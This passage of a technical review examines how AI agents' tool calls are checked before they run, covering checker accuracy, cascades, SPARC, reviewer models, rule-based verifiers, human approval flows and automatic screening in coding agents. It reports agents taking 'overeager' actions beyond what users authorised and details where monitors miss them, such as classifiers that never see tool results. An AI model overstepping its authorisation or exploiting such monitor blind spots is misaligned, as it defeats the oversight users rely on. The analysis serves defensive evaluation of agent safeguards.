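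Agarwal and colleagues also showed that a checker can help an agent from the same model family. Their reward models, built on Qwen2.5, improved the single-turn accuracy of all five Qwen3 agents in their Berkeley tests. But the reward models had been trained on many labelled errors, so these results are weak evidence of how well one Qwen model would judge another if simply asked to.

The "I Don't Know" filter of Broecker and colleagues compares the agent's repeated answers without using a second language model, so it fails when the agent repeats the same mistake. In one case, the user asked for the average of a list of decimal numbers, and all five calls passed whole numbers. A checker that compared the call with the request could detect this error.

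A filter trained on one agent's calls usually worked only slightly worse on another's. Broecker and colleagues conclude that the filter mainly detects how hard a function-calling request is, not one model's quirks. If so, a checker may struggle with many of the same requests as the agent, even if the two models come from different families. The agents in this test were small, so stronger checkers may have less trouble with the requests that confused these agents.

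### Using a cheap score to select calls

A developer can reduce the cost of running a checker by sending it only the calls that a cheaper score marks as risky, an arrangement called a cascade. In tests by Ye and colleagues on requests with several tools and one call, the 30% of calls with the highest sequence likelihood scores contained about 65% of the wrong calls and 26% of the correct ones. Suppose a checker then judges those calls with 79% recall and a 21% false alarm rate, one of the combinations compatible with Granite Guardian's balanced accuracy. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, the cascade would catch about 51% of all wrong calls and flag about 5% of all correct ones.

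| Method | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls stopped | Precision if 10% of calls are wrong | Checks per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score alone | 65% | 26% | 22% | 0 |
| Checker on every call | 79% | 21% | 29% | 100 |
| Token score, then checker | 51% | 5% | 51% | 30 |

The cascade makes 70% fewer checks and stops far fewer correct calls, but it also catches fewer wrong ones, because errors that the agent made with high confidence never reach the checker.

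The agent's and the checker's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the agent is confident about "my last order" because the phrase seems clear, the checker may find it clear too. The cascade then loses little by skipping the check, because the checker would have approved the call anyway. With these rates, the cascade could catch between 44% and 65% of wrong calls, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

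Zou and colleagues measured savings from a related arrangement, in which the small model's score determines when to generate and compare alternatives. With MiniMax-M2.7, their best version generated and compared alternatives at 3.4% of steps and raised the cost by 9%. Comparing alternatives at every step raised the cost by 126% with the untrained small model and by 235% with the agent's own model.

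The 9% leaves out the small model, which Zou and colleagues treat as free because it runs locally. But the hardware costs money, and this version calls the small model twice for every action the agent proposes, once to write a checklist and once to score the action. With an average of 46 actions per task, that is more than 90 extra calls. If each took two seconds, the checks would add about three minutes to a task.

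The gain in accuracy is also modest. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, about nine more tasks out of 500, and repeated runs varied by roughly a percentage point. The researchers had also chosen this agent's threshold using a subset of 202 tasks. The similar gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is somewhat better evidence because they fixed its threshold in advance.

The choice of steps matters more than their number. In a preliminary test, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks when alternatives were compared only as it was about to finish (4% of steps), and 75.0% when they were compared at every fifth step (21% of steps). Frequent comparisons could also do harm. On the 202 tasks, results with one trained checker fell from 72.3% when it intervened at about 0.5% of steps to 67.2% when it intervened at every step, slightly below the result without a checker.

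A checker that only accepts or rejects a call costs less than these comparisons, because the agent doesn't have to write alternatives. Zou and colleagues give an example in which reading the conversation accounts for 80% of an agent's cost and writing accounts for the rest. If a checker priced the same as the agent rereads the conversation before every call and answers with one word, the total cost rises by about 80%. Checking 30% of calls raises it by about 24%, and checking 5% raises it by 4%. A smaller checker would add less, and one that writes out its reasons would add more.

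The developer can also choose which calls to check by the cost of an error. If 10% of product lookups are wrong and each wastes 10 cents, a checker with 79% recall saves at most 0.8 cents per lookup, so a check that costs one cent isn't worth making. For a 500-dollar payment, the same check is worth making even if only one payment in 10,000 is wrong, as long as false alarms are rare or cheap to resolve. Payments should therefore go to the checker even when the agent's token probabilities are high.

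## Experiments in which flagged calls are blocked or repaired

A checker can score well on a test of labelled calls and still make an agent worse, because the test doesn't measure how false alarms change what the agent does next. Suppose a customer has given her order number and the agent writes the correct refund call, but the checker flags it. The agent may then try a different number or ask her for information she has already given.

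A closed-loop experiment should therefore report two quantities. Errors fixed is the share of wrong calls that the intervention turns into correct ones. Correct calls broken is the share of correct calls that it turns into wrong ones. If a share *e* of calls is wrong at first, and the intervention fixes a share *s* of those and breaks a share *b* of the rest, accuracy changes by

*e*·*s* − (1 − *e*)·*b*.

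If 10 of every 100 calls are wrong, a checker that leads the agent to fix half of them gains five correct calls. It loses all five if it also leads the agent to break 5.6% of the 90 correct calls. The shares fixed and broken are the *s* and *b* in the earlier threshold for repair, but a labelled test cannot measure them because they depend on how the agent reacts to a flag.

### SPARC

SPARC, the pre-tool component of IBM's toolkit, checks the form of a call against fixed rules and then has language models judge its meaning, including whether the agent has met the tool's prerequisites. A third layer converts units and formats. If a tool expects cents and the agent passes 8 for a refund of eight dollars, this layer could write code to convert the 8 to 800.

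The software runs a call only if SPARC approves it. After a rejection, the agent receives the type of problem, the evidence for it and a suggested correction, then tries again. In an example from *SPARC*, the component's documentation page, the agent adds a letter to the email address the user gave. A schema validator would accept the misspelt address.

Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They used the static checks and two judgements of meaning, but not the conversion layer. In the table, pass^1 is the average success rate and pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts. The two Mistral rows differ in how many steps the agent could take.

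| Agent | pass^1 without SPARC | pass^1 with SPARC | pass^4 without SPARC | pass^4 with SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 48.5% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini, checked by GPT-4o | 17.5% | 18.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Mistral Large, 35 steps | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large, 60 steps | 12% | 13% | 0% | 4% |

Wright and colleagues point out that the gains grow with the number of attempts that must succeed, and suggest that SPARC mostly fixes runs that would otherwise have narrowly failed. But the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 50 tasks attempted four times each, which would mean GPT-4o completed 97 of 200 runs with SPARC and 94 without it. The documentation lists a 300% improvement in pass^4 for GPT-4o mini, but that is a rise from one task to four. No agent did worse with SPARC, which is mild evidence that it helps, but chance could explain any one of these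 gains.

On FC-RewardBench, with a different model as judge, SPARC classified 88% of labelled calls correctly. GPT-4o's success rate nevertheless rose by only 1.5 points. Wrong calls may cause few of the failures on these tasks, or the agent may not manage to correct the calls that SPARC rejects. SPARC may also have made nearly as many runs fail as it saved, for example 20 against 23. Success rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

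### Counting repairs and damage

In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) report the share of wrong calls that a reviewer model fixed ("helpfulness") and the share of correct calls that it broke ("harmfulness"). In their experiments at Apple, GPT-4o wrote the calls, and the reviewer read each one before it ran and returned comments until it approved the call or reached a limit. With o3-mini as the reviewer, they report 36.8% helpfulness and 11.7% harmfulness on the curated Berkeley requests.

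These percentages cannot both mean what the paper's abstract says. GPT-4o alone got 90.9% right on the requests that need a tool. Fixing 36.8% of its errors would add 3.3 points and breaking 11.7% of its correct calls would remove 10.6, so accuracy would fall to about 84%, but the measured accuracy rose to 91.8%. If the helpfulness figure is right for these requests, the reviewer must have broken only about 2.7% of the correct calls. The paper later formally defines both figures as shares of all test cases, which is also impossible because GPT-4o got fewer than 36.8% of the cases wrong.

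The ratio would be a poor guide even with clear definitions. This agent writes ten correct calls for every wrong one, so a reviewer improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong calls at more than ten times the rate at which it breaks correct ones. A reviewer with a ratio of three to one would lower accuracy.

The reviewer helped most when no tool suited the request and the agent should have made no call, raising accuracy on those requests from 84.9% to 91.0%. A reviewer that flags calls readily will stop some necessary calls along with the unnecessary ones. On a harder set of requests from the benchmark's community, GPT-4o as reviewer raised accuracy from 77.6% to 82.2% when no tool suited the request, but lowered it from 79.2% to 77.5% when a tool was needed.

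The reviewer sometimes objected that valid calls were incomplete because they had no results, although no tool had run yet. This caused redundant rounds of revision in 23% of cases. Adding an instruction that a tool call needs no accompanying answer reduced the share to 8%.

Ta and colleagues also tested the arrangement on τ²-bench, where the best version raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. They published the share of failures due to each cause. The table converts those shares into failures per 100 tasks, assuming they describe the best version.

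| Cause of failure | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a company policy | 16 | 8 |
| Ignoring earlier context | 12 | 7 |
| Wrong tool | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong arguments | 8 | 8 |
| Unwanted extra text | 5 | 12 |

The reviewer halved policy violations, such as booking a flight before checking for seats. Wrong tools and wrong arguments, the errors most like the invented order number, caused as many failures as before. The reviewer also caused new failures by pushing the agent to say more than the benchmark called for.

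*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) is a company's evaluation of its own business assistant. It calculates the share of errors fixed by multiplying the share that the checker detects by the share of those that the agent then repairs. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the checker detected about 20% of the failures and the system repaired about 75% of those, so it fixed 15%. These six tasks account for 1.5 of the 11 percentage points by which the whole system beat the bare model. Dastidar observed no case in which the checker spoiled a correct task. When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the checking, the system rescued two tasks instead of six.

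This checker works after the action. The software saves the spreadsheet, recalculates it and compares the values with the request. That works for a file, which can still be corrected, but it is too late once a refund has been issued. The following arithmetic also applies to checks made before execution. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. Fixing 15% of the errors at every step raises that to 65%. But if the checker also flags 10% of the correct steps, and the agent breaks one in ten of those while trying to fix them, success falls to 59%, slightly lower than with no checker.

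### Reviewing calls at random

Comparing runs with and without a reviewer measures the effect of reviewing every call, but a developer who wants to review only some calls needs to know which reviews help. To measure this, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, used a virtual coin toss before each tool call to decide whether a reviewer would examine it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Calls that weren't selected for review ran directly. Because each call was randomized separately, a single run contained many small experiments.

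For each call, let *A* be 1 if the reviewer examined it and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if the whole task succeeded. A statistical model predicts the chance of success with a review, *m*₁, and without one, *m*₀. The estimated effect of the review is the average over all calls of one type of

*m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2*A*(*Y* − *m*₁) − 2(1 − *A*)(*Y* − *m*₀).

The last two terms correct the predictions using the observed outcomes. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on anything in the conversation, errors in the predictions cancel out on average.

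The result is the effect of one review when later calls still have a 50% chance of review. The effect can differ when no reviews follow, because a later review might catch the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues also estimate the effect of a review with no later reviews and the effect of always reviewing one type of call, but these estimates need stronger assumptions about how the effect of a review varies.

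On τ-bench's retail tasks, reviewing calls raised GPT-5 nano's task success, both for reads (calls that only look something up) and for writes (calls that change something). The effect was clearest for identifying the customer, fetching order details, cancelling orders and changing items. The confidence interval for changing the payment method included zero. Reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's reads had an effect close to zero on average, but reviewing its lookups of account details helped.

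These results complicate the popular practice of checking only writes to save money. An agent that looks up the wrong customer may then change the wrong order, and a checker that sees only the later call may find that it matches the conversation perfectly. The loss from a wrong read should therefore include the damage from writes that depend on it. If it includes only the read's direct damage, which is zero, the cost threshold suggests letting the read run.

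Sawarni and colleagues also directly tested nine policies that each reviewed every call of one type and no others. With 456 runs per policy, all nine had higher estimated success than never reviewing. However, the agent was a small model, and the reviewer was GPT-6 Luna with a high reasoning setting. When such a reviewer replaces a call, part of the gain may come from having a stronger model choose the call, and a developer could get that part by using the stronger model as the agent.

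On a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, the team compared 49 overlapping groups of calls. Reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised GPT-5 nano's score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). However, even if reviews did nothing, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance, and the intervals are not adjusted for this. Sawarni and colleagues therefore recommend a separate trial before anyone relies on such a result.

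### A verifier for clicks and keystrokes

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a recurring computer task, such as filing an expense report, into a script. The script mixes ordinary code with calls to models that find buttons or read the screen. It can go wrong when the screen is not as expected, so a vision-language model checks each action that changes the computer's state.

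The actions that need a check include clicks, typing, scrolling, keyboard shortcuts, changes to spreadsheet cells and shell commands. Taking a screenshot or reading a page needs no check. Calculations inside the script need none either, because their results cannot conflict with what is on the screen. If it is unclear which group an action belongs to, the system checks it.

The verifier receives the task, the action, an explanation of the step, the current screen and a list of completed steps. It answers "yes" if the action should run now and "no" otherwise. The score is the same ratio as for the checkers in the previous section, except that "no" marks a bad action here. The score counts spellings such as "No" and "N" together if they are among the 20 most likely tokens. If the reply contains neither answer, the action runs.

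The system blocks an action when this score reaches a threshold θ. To choose θ, the developer first runs the verifier without letting it block anything. A run that succeeds contains no wrong actions by assumption, so any action in it that scores above θ would have been a wrong block. The developer sets a limit ε on the share of successful runs with at least one wrong block, then picks

θ* = min{θ : wrong-block rate(θ) ≤ ε}.

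A lower threshold catches more errors, so this rule catches as many as the limit allows. Suh and colleagues limit wrong blocks because people who automate a routine task expect it to run without interruption. The researchers assume that separate safeguards cover irreversible steps such as a final payment.

They tested two verifier models with θ at 0.78. To produce errors, they started correct scripts from unexpected computer states, which gave 24 actions that the verifier should have blocked.

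| Verifier | Correct runs wrongly blocked | Bad actions missed | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 | 1.5 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 of 24 | 1.6 seconds |

At the same threshold, the second model catches more bad actions than the first but also stops more good runs. Raising the second model's threshold might produce the first model's results, so this difference does not show which is the better detector.

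The test conditions also favoured the verifier. Scripts often contain steps that look destructive on their own, such as closing a program so that a later step can edit its file. In one set of scripts, 99.9% of the checked actions had no comment explaining them, so another model added comments before the test. The test also started the computer in an unexpected state, and the researchers had extended the verifier's instructions to cover kinds of error that the original version missed in that condition.

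Suh and colleagues do not report how many tasks the scripts complete with and without the verifier. A rough calculation suggests that the verifier could lower the number. Suppose a script completes 90 of 100 runs and each of the other ten contains one bad action. The first verifier would block three of the bad runs and up to about eight of the good ones. If a general agent takes over after a block and succeeds 56% of the time, as the ordinary agent with GPT-5.6 Terra did on one benchmark, it would complete between one and two of the blocked bad runs and fail about three of the blocked good ones.

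#### Why check reversible actions?

Many safeguards ask for confirmation only before an irreversible step. Suh and colleagues object that a reversible action can fail without anyone noticing. A click on an email field is harmless, but if a cookie banner covers the field, the click has no effect and every later step runs on a page in the wrong state. There may also be no undo, or no later part of the system may detect that one is needed.

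Checking each action also partly replaces checking results. Each action in the script is written for the screen that should appear if the previous action worked, so when a click fails, the verifier can detect the mismatch one step later. This only works when there is a screen to check. Suh and colleagues say that actions with no visible state, such as sending mail directly through a mail service, need a different safeguard. Most of the tool calls in the earlier sections have no visible state.

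### Rules instead of predictions

A deterministic check gives the same answer every time and needs no model. Althoubi (2026) argues in *Look Before You Leap* that agents should use such checks much more. The paper distinguishes clean failures, in which the software refuses an action and the agent can try again, from silent failures, in which the action does the wrong thing but the software reports success. The checks are meant to turn silent failures into clean ones, though they also block some good actions.

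For shell commands, Althoubi's verifier checks whether the program exists, whether the syntax is valid, and whether the program's help text lists the command's options. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, valid syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
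| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms come from real options that the verifier failed to find in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of the first two checks, and warning the agent about suspicious options. With stored help texts, the checks take about 2.6 milliseconds per command.

The percentages depend on how Althoubi built the test. Four-fifths of the commands were invalid, in four equal groups, two of which contain exactly the errors that the first two checks detect. Skipping ambiguous options did not lower recall because none of the invented errors involved one. Only 42 commands came from a real model, and all were valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, about four of every five flags would be false alarms, even with the last version.

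The experiment on code edits compared two ways for an agent to identify the code it wants to change, by line number and by quoting it. When someone had added or removed a line above the target, edits by line number silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never did, because the software refused any edit whose quote did not match exactly one place in the file. A cautious version that allowed approximate matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. However, on shifted or reindented code it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for looser matching.

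The refund tool could use the same idea. If it required the order's date as well as its number, the software could check that they match. An agent that gave Monday's date but the number of Wednesday's order would get an error instead of refunding the wrong purchase.

This would not work if the agent had misunderstood the customer and meant to refund Wednesday's order, because the number and the date would match and the refund would run. Althoubi acknowledges that the verifier checks only whether the software can carry out the action as written, not whether the action matches what anyone intended. A valid command with a harmful effect passes, as does a correctly placed edit that contains a logical error. Althoubi did not measure how much the checks improve a running agent.

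#### Rules in running agents

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) added one rule to a running agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Under this rule, no call may change anything until the agent has successfully called a tool named `log_verification`.

| Agent | Changes made before verification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| One rule on writes | 0% (none of 467) | 49.0% |
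| Fixed phases with limited actions | 4.4% | 20.0% |

The zero is expected because the software forbids such calls, but the rule also did not lower task success. The agent in the last row, which had to work through fixed phases with their own permitted actions, solved fewer than half as many tasks as the agent with no rule and made unverified changes just as often. A rule on a few specific calls lets the agent choose how to reach them. Whether the rule guarantees a real verification depends on what `log_verification` checks, because a model can call that tool without good reason too.

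*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests similar rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The benchmark grades a run by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment without the rules. If the record includes rejected calls, the replay carries them out, and the agent can fail because of changes it never made. The researchers therefore delete rejected calls from the record before grading.

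*NOMOS* (2026) translates a written company policy into rules for calls that change something, and compares them with a language model that judges the same calls. Across 250 simulated conversations, the average success rates differed by 0.4 points, and the interval allows for a difference of about five points in either direction. The model refused 173 calls in 347 judgements. Conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with the model and 21.3 seconds with the rules, which take about three microseconds per call.

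There is therefore a strong case for using rules wherever a company can write down what must be true before a call. A rule that an agent must look up an order before refunding it would stop the refund for the invented order 73184 without estimating any probability. It would not stop the agent from refunding the wrong order from a list it had just looked up. Catching that error requires judging what the customer meant, so it makes sense to run the rules first and use the checker only on calls that pass them.

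### Block, explain, resample, rewrite or ask

Ta and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of ways to handle doubtful calls, because they used the same agent and benchmark throughout. In one setup, the reviewer returned its reasons and the agent tried again. In the others, the agent wrote five candidates, and the reviewer either picked one or scored each. The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks solved when the reviewer had a short general prompt and when it had a longer one written for the benchmark.

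| Response | Reviewer's prompt | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | none | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Return reasons | general | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Return reasons | tailored | 40.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Pick one of five | general | 42.7% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 47.3% |
| Pick one of five | tailored | 48.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
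| Score all five | general | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Score all five | tailored | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

The large advantage that Ta and colleagues report for returning reasons over resampling comes entirely from telecom tasks. On airline and retail tasks, returning reasons did slightly worse than no reviewer, while scoring five candidates with the tailored prompt raised the average of the two domains by about four points. With that prompt, scoring also had the higher overall average. These are averages of three runs, so differences of a few points may be chance. A developer would have to test both methods on their own tasks.

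Resampling can help only if at least one of the candidate calls is correct. If nobody has supplied the order number, five refund calls may contain five invented numbers, and the reviewer can only choose among them. If the agent instead receives the reason for the flag, such as "the customer gave no order number", it can look up the customer's orders. This requires an extra round of generation for every flagged call, including false alarms.

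The added time varies enormously between methods.

| Method | Added time |
|---|---|
| Policy rules in *NOMOS* | about 3 microseconds per call |
| Althoubi's command checks | about 2.6 milliseconds per command |
| Suh and colleagues' verifier | about 1.5 seconds per action |
| SPARC | about 2.5 seconds per call |
| Model as verifier in *NOMOS* | about 16 seconds per conversation, compared with rules |
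| Ta and colleagues' reviewer, with revisions | about 226 seconds per conversation |

Adding the reviewer made τ²-bench conversations take 2.4 times as long. Single requests, which took the agent alone 1.3 seconds, took 6.2 times as long.

Letting the reviewer rewrite the call saves the agent a second attempt, but the new call needs its own check. Reviewers also fill gaps with assumptions. In an example by Ta and colleagues, the user asks for the weather in New York without mentioning a unit, and the reviewer rejects a call in Celsius on the grounds that American cities should default to Fahrenheit. A wrong guess is harmful when the missing detail is an order number rather than a temperature unit.

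Only asking the user can supply information that is neither in the conversation nor available from a tool, but this response also has the least evidence. Sawarni and colleagues let their reviewer ask the customer, but they estimate the effect of review as a whole, combining approving, replacing and asking. Even a separate estimate from a benchmark with simulated customers would miss most of the burden that a needless question puts on a real customer, because simulated customers answer at once and never lose patience.

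## Evidence from deployed systems and human reviewers

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

If 97% of tool calls are fine, a careful reviewer would approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Distinguishing careful reviewers from inattentive ones takes an experiment with known bad calls, and Anthropic has run one. Most of the evidence from deployed systems, including that experiment, concerns dangerous or unauthorised actions rather than hallucinated calls.

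### What an operator can do with a pending call

Agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, can pause a call and save the agent's state until someone decides what to do. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for one such framework, lists four decisions:

- `approve` runs the call as the agent wrote it.
- `edit` changes the arguments first, such as the recipient of an email.
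- `reject` skips the call and returns the reviewer's feedback to the agent.
- `respond` sends the reviewer's answer back in place of the tool's result.

A reviewer who knows the number of Monday's order could edit the refund call, and one who doesn't could reject it and tell the agent to look up the customer's orders. Choosing `respond` would be a mistake, because the agent treats the reviewer's message as a successful result and might tell the customer that her refund has gone through. LangChain also advises reviewers to keep edits small, since a large change can lead the model to change its approach and run the tool again.

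OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, which covers its library for building agents, describes only approval and rejection. Approval normally applies to one call, but the application can extend it to all later calls to the same tool in that run. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, from the framework that Healy and colleagues used, describes a similar "trust" option that lasts for the session, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes one for its coding agent, Codex. These options are risky for refunds because a person may check the first order number carefully and choose to trust the tool, and a second refund with an invented number would then run without a prompt.

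The simplest rule pauses calls by tool name, so every refund waits for approval and every lookup runs. LangChain and OpenAI also let developers supply a function that inspects the arguments. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email needs approval only if its subject contains "refund". Neither company describes a learned detector as part of this feature, but a developer could call one from the function.

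When an agent resumes after a pause for human review, LangChain reruns the function that determines whether to pause. If the second run doesn't trigger a pause, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector based on repeated sampling could easily cause this by scoring a call at 0.51 the first time and 0.49 the second. The developer therefore has to save the first verdict and reuse it.

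In one mode, tools can also run twice when a reviewer answers several pending calls together. If one answer is invalid, the other tools may run while their calls still appear to be waiting. Answering those calls again repeats the action, such as paying a refund.

A call can also become outdated while it waits for approval. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes approvals that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. During that time the customer may have received her money another way, so the application should check the order again after the approval arrives.

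### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. In the protocol's July 2026 version, *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so an application that never asks anyone can still conform. The document also leaves the design of the interaction to developers.

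It also recommends showing the user the tool's inputs before making the call, mainly to prevent data leaks. The user would then see the order number 73184, but few customers remember their order numbers.

The Model Context Protocol keeps no session, so a server that has to remember something between calls can return an identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model copies into later calls. This gives the model more identifiers to get wrong. The protocol advises servers to check that the caller may use each identifier, but this check would pass if the agent used another basket belonging to the same customer.

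A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, which the application can ask the user for. A refund server could request the order number this way, but only if it detected that the number was missing, which it wouldn't if the model had filled the field with an invented one.

### Products that screen calls automatically

Some products now have software review calls in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It works much like the cascade described earlier:

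1. Fixed rules let through tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and edits to files inside the project.
2. For other actions, a language model answers in a single token whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it answers yes, it reads the same input again and reasons before giving a final verdict.
4. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

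Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do. When the agent tries to act outside the sandbox, a second agent, the reviewer, can approve or refuse the action (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The reviewer gives reasons when it refuses. The user can then approve one retry, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer also sees the retry and may refuse again.

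Microsoft's *Task Adherence* describes the product closest to a detector for hallucinated calls, a check for tool calls that do not fit what the user asked. In one example, a customer asks how much data she has used this month, and the agent is about to call `change_data_plan`. In another, the user asks the agent to write an email, and the agent is about to send it. The check returns true or false, with a reason when it finds a problem. Microsoft recommends blocking flagged calls or passing them to a person.

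The sample request in Microsoft's *Quickstart Task Adherence* includes earlier tool results, so the check has the information needed to detect an order number without a source. Microsoft publishes no error rates for the check in this documentation, so it is unknown whether it detects such errors. The company doesn't explain the method either, though its *Guardrails overview* attributes risk flags on Microsoft's agent platform to classification models.

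| Product | What it looks for | Sees earlier tool results | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | No | Yes |
| Codex Auto-review | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Yes | Yes |
| Task Adherence | Calls that do not fit the request | Yes | None in its documentation |

The security company Lakera sells both fixed lists of permitted and forbidden tools and a detector for dangerous departures from the task, as described in its *Agent Behavior Defense*. The detector is still in beta, and Lakera has set it to avoid false alarms, which means it misses some marginal cases. Suh and colleagues set their verifier's threshold in a similar way. Lakera advises customers to begin in a mode that only records detections, and to review those before allowing the software to block anything.

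### Published rates for automatic screening

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls that its employees' agents had made. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Auto-review approved requests that users had already approved, and how often it refused synthetic overeager actions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode by other researchers, who gave the agent 128 variations on four routine tasks, such as deleting old code branches and cancelling a computing job. Many of the requests were deliberately vague.

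| Test | Legitimate actions stopped | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Auto mode, both passes | 0.4% | 17% |
| Codex Auto-review | at most 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, stress test | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4% per call would still affect about 8% of 20-call tasks. The agent continues after a block, so a false alarm usually leads only to a retry.

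The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

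The 0.9% for Codex is an upper limit because users may have approved some of those requests without reading them, in which case the refusal was right. It also covers only requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

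Auto mode did much worse in the stress test. Claude Opus labelled the agent's 253 actions, with some human checking, and judged that 142 should have been blocked. Auto mode blocked 27 of those. BestHub's rates for the 160 actions that reached the classifier imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached it because the fixed rules had already let them through, so a better classifier could not have stopped them. The vague requests probably explain many of the other 64 misses, since the classifier has difficulty judging consent. However, this is a second-hand account, and the labels depend on how one model interpreted what a vague request permits.

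### Why these rates do not apply to hallucinated calls

A tool call can be dangerous without being hallucinated. An agent may find a real password in a file, copy it correctly and use it without permission. A hallucinated call may also look safe, such as an eight-dollar refund for the wrong order.

Auto mode cannot reliably distinguish an invented value from a real one, because its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the results of those calls. Anthropic acknowledges this with an example much like the refund. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because attackers can hide instructions in tool results, and because adding the results and the agent's messages made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions.

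In the refund example, the classifier would receive the customer's request for her money back and a call containing a number she never gave. It would receive the same kind of call if the agent had properly looked up Monday's order. It might block both calls or allow both, but its recall on overeager actions doesn't measure how well it tells them apart.

The Codex reviewer sees tool results, and OpenAI says the reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could discover that order number 73184 has no source. But its policy concerns leaked secrets, weakened security and irreversible damage, so it may still approve a small refund to the wrong order.

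### How well people review

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on a coding task with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

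Comparing auto mode's decisions with the testers' is more useful for designing a system. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If auto mode had sent the 937 commands it flagged to the testers instead of blocking them, the testers would have approved 800, assuming the flag didn't make them more careful. Having people review only the commands auto mode allowed would have caught six more, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A warning with a reason would presumably attract more attention than a routine prompt, but the experiment did not test one.

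These results suggest that the 10% miss rate assumed in the earlier reviewer cost model is too low. Under that model, with a miss rate of 86%, it would always be cheaper to either run or block a 500-dollar payment than to send it to a reviewer.

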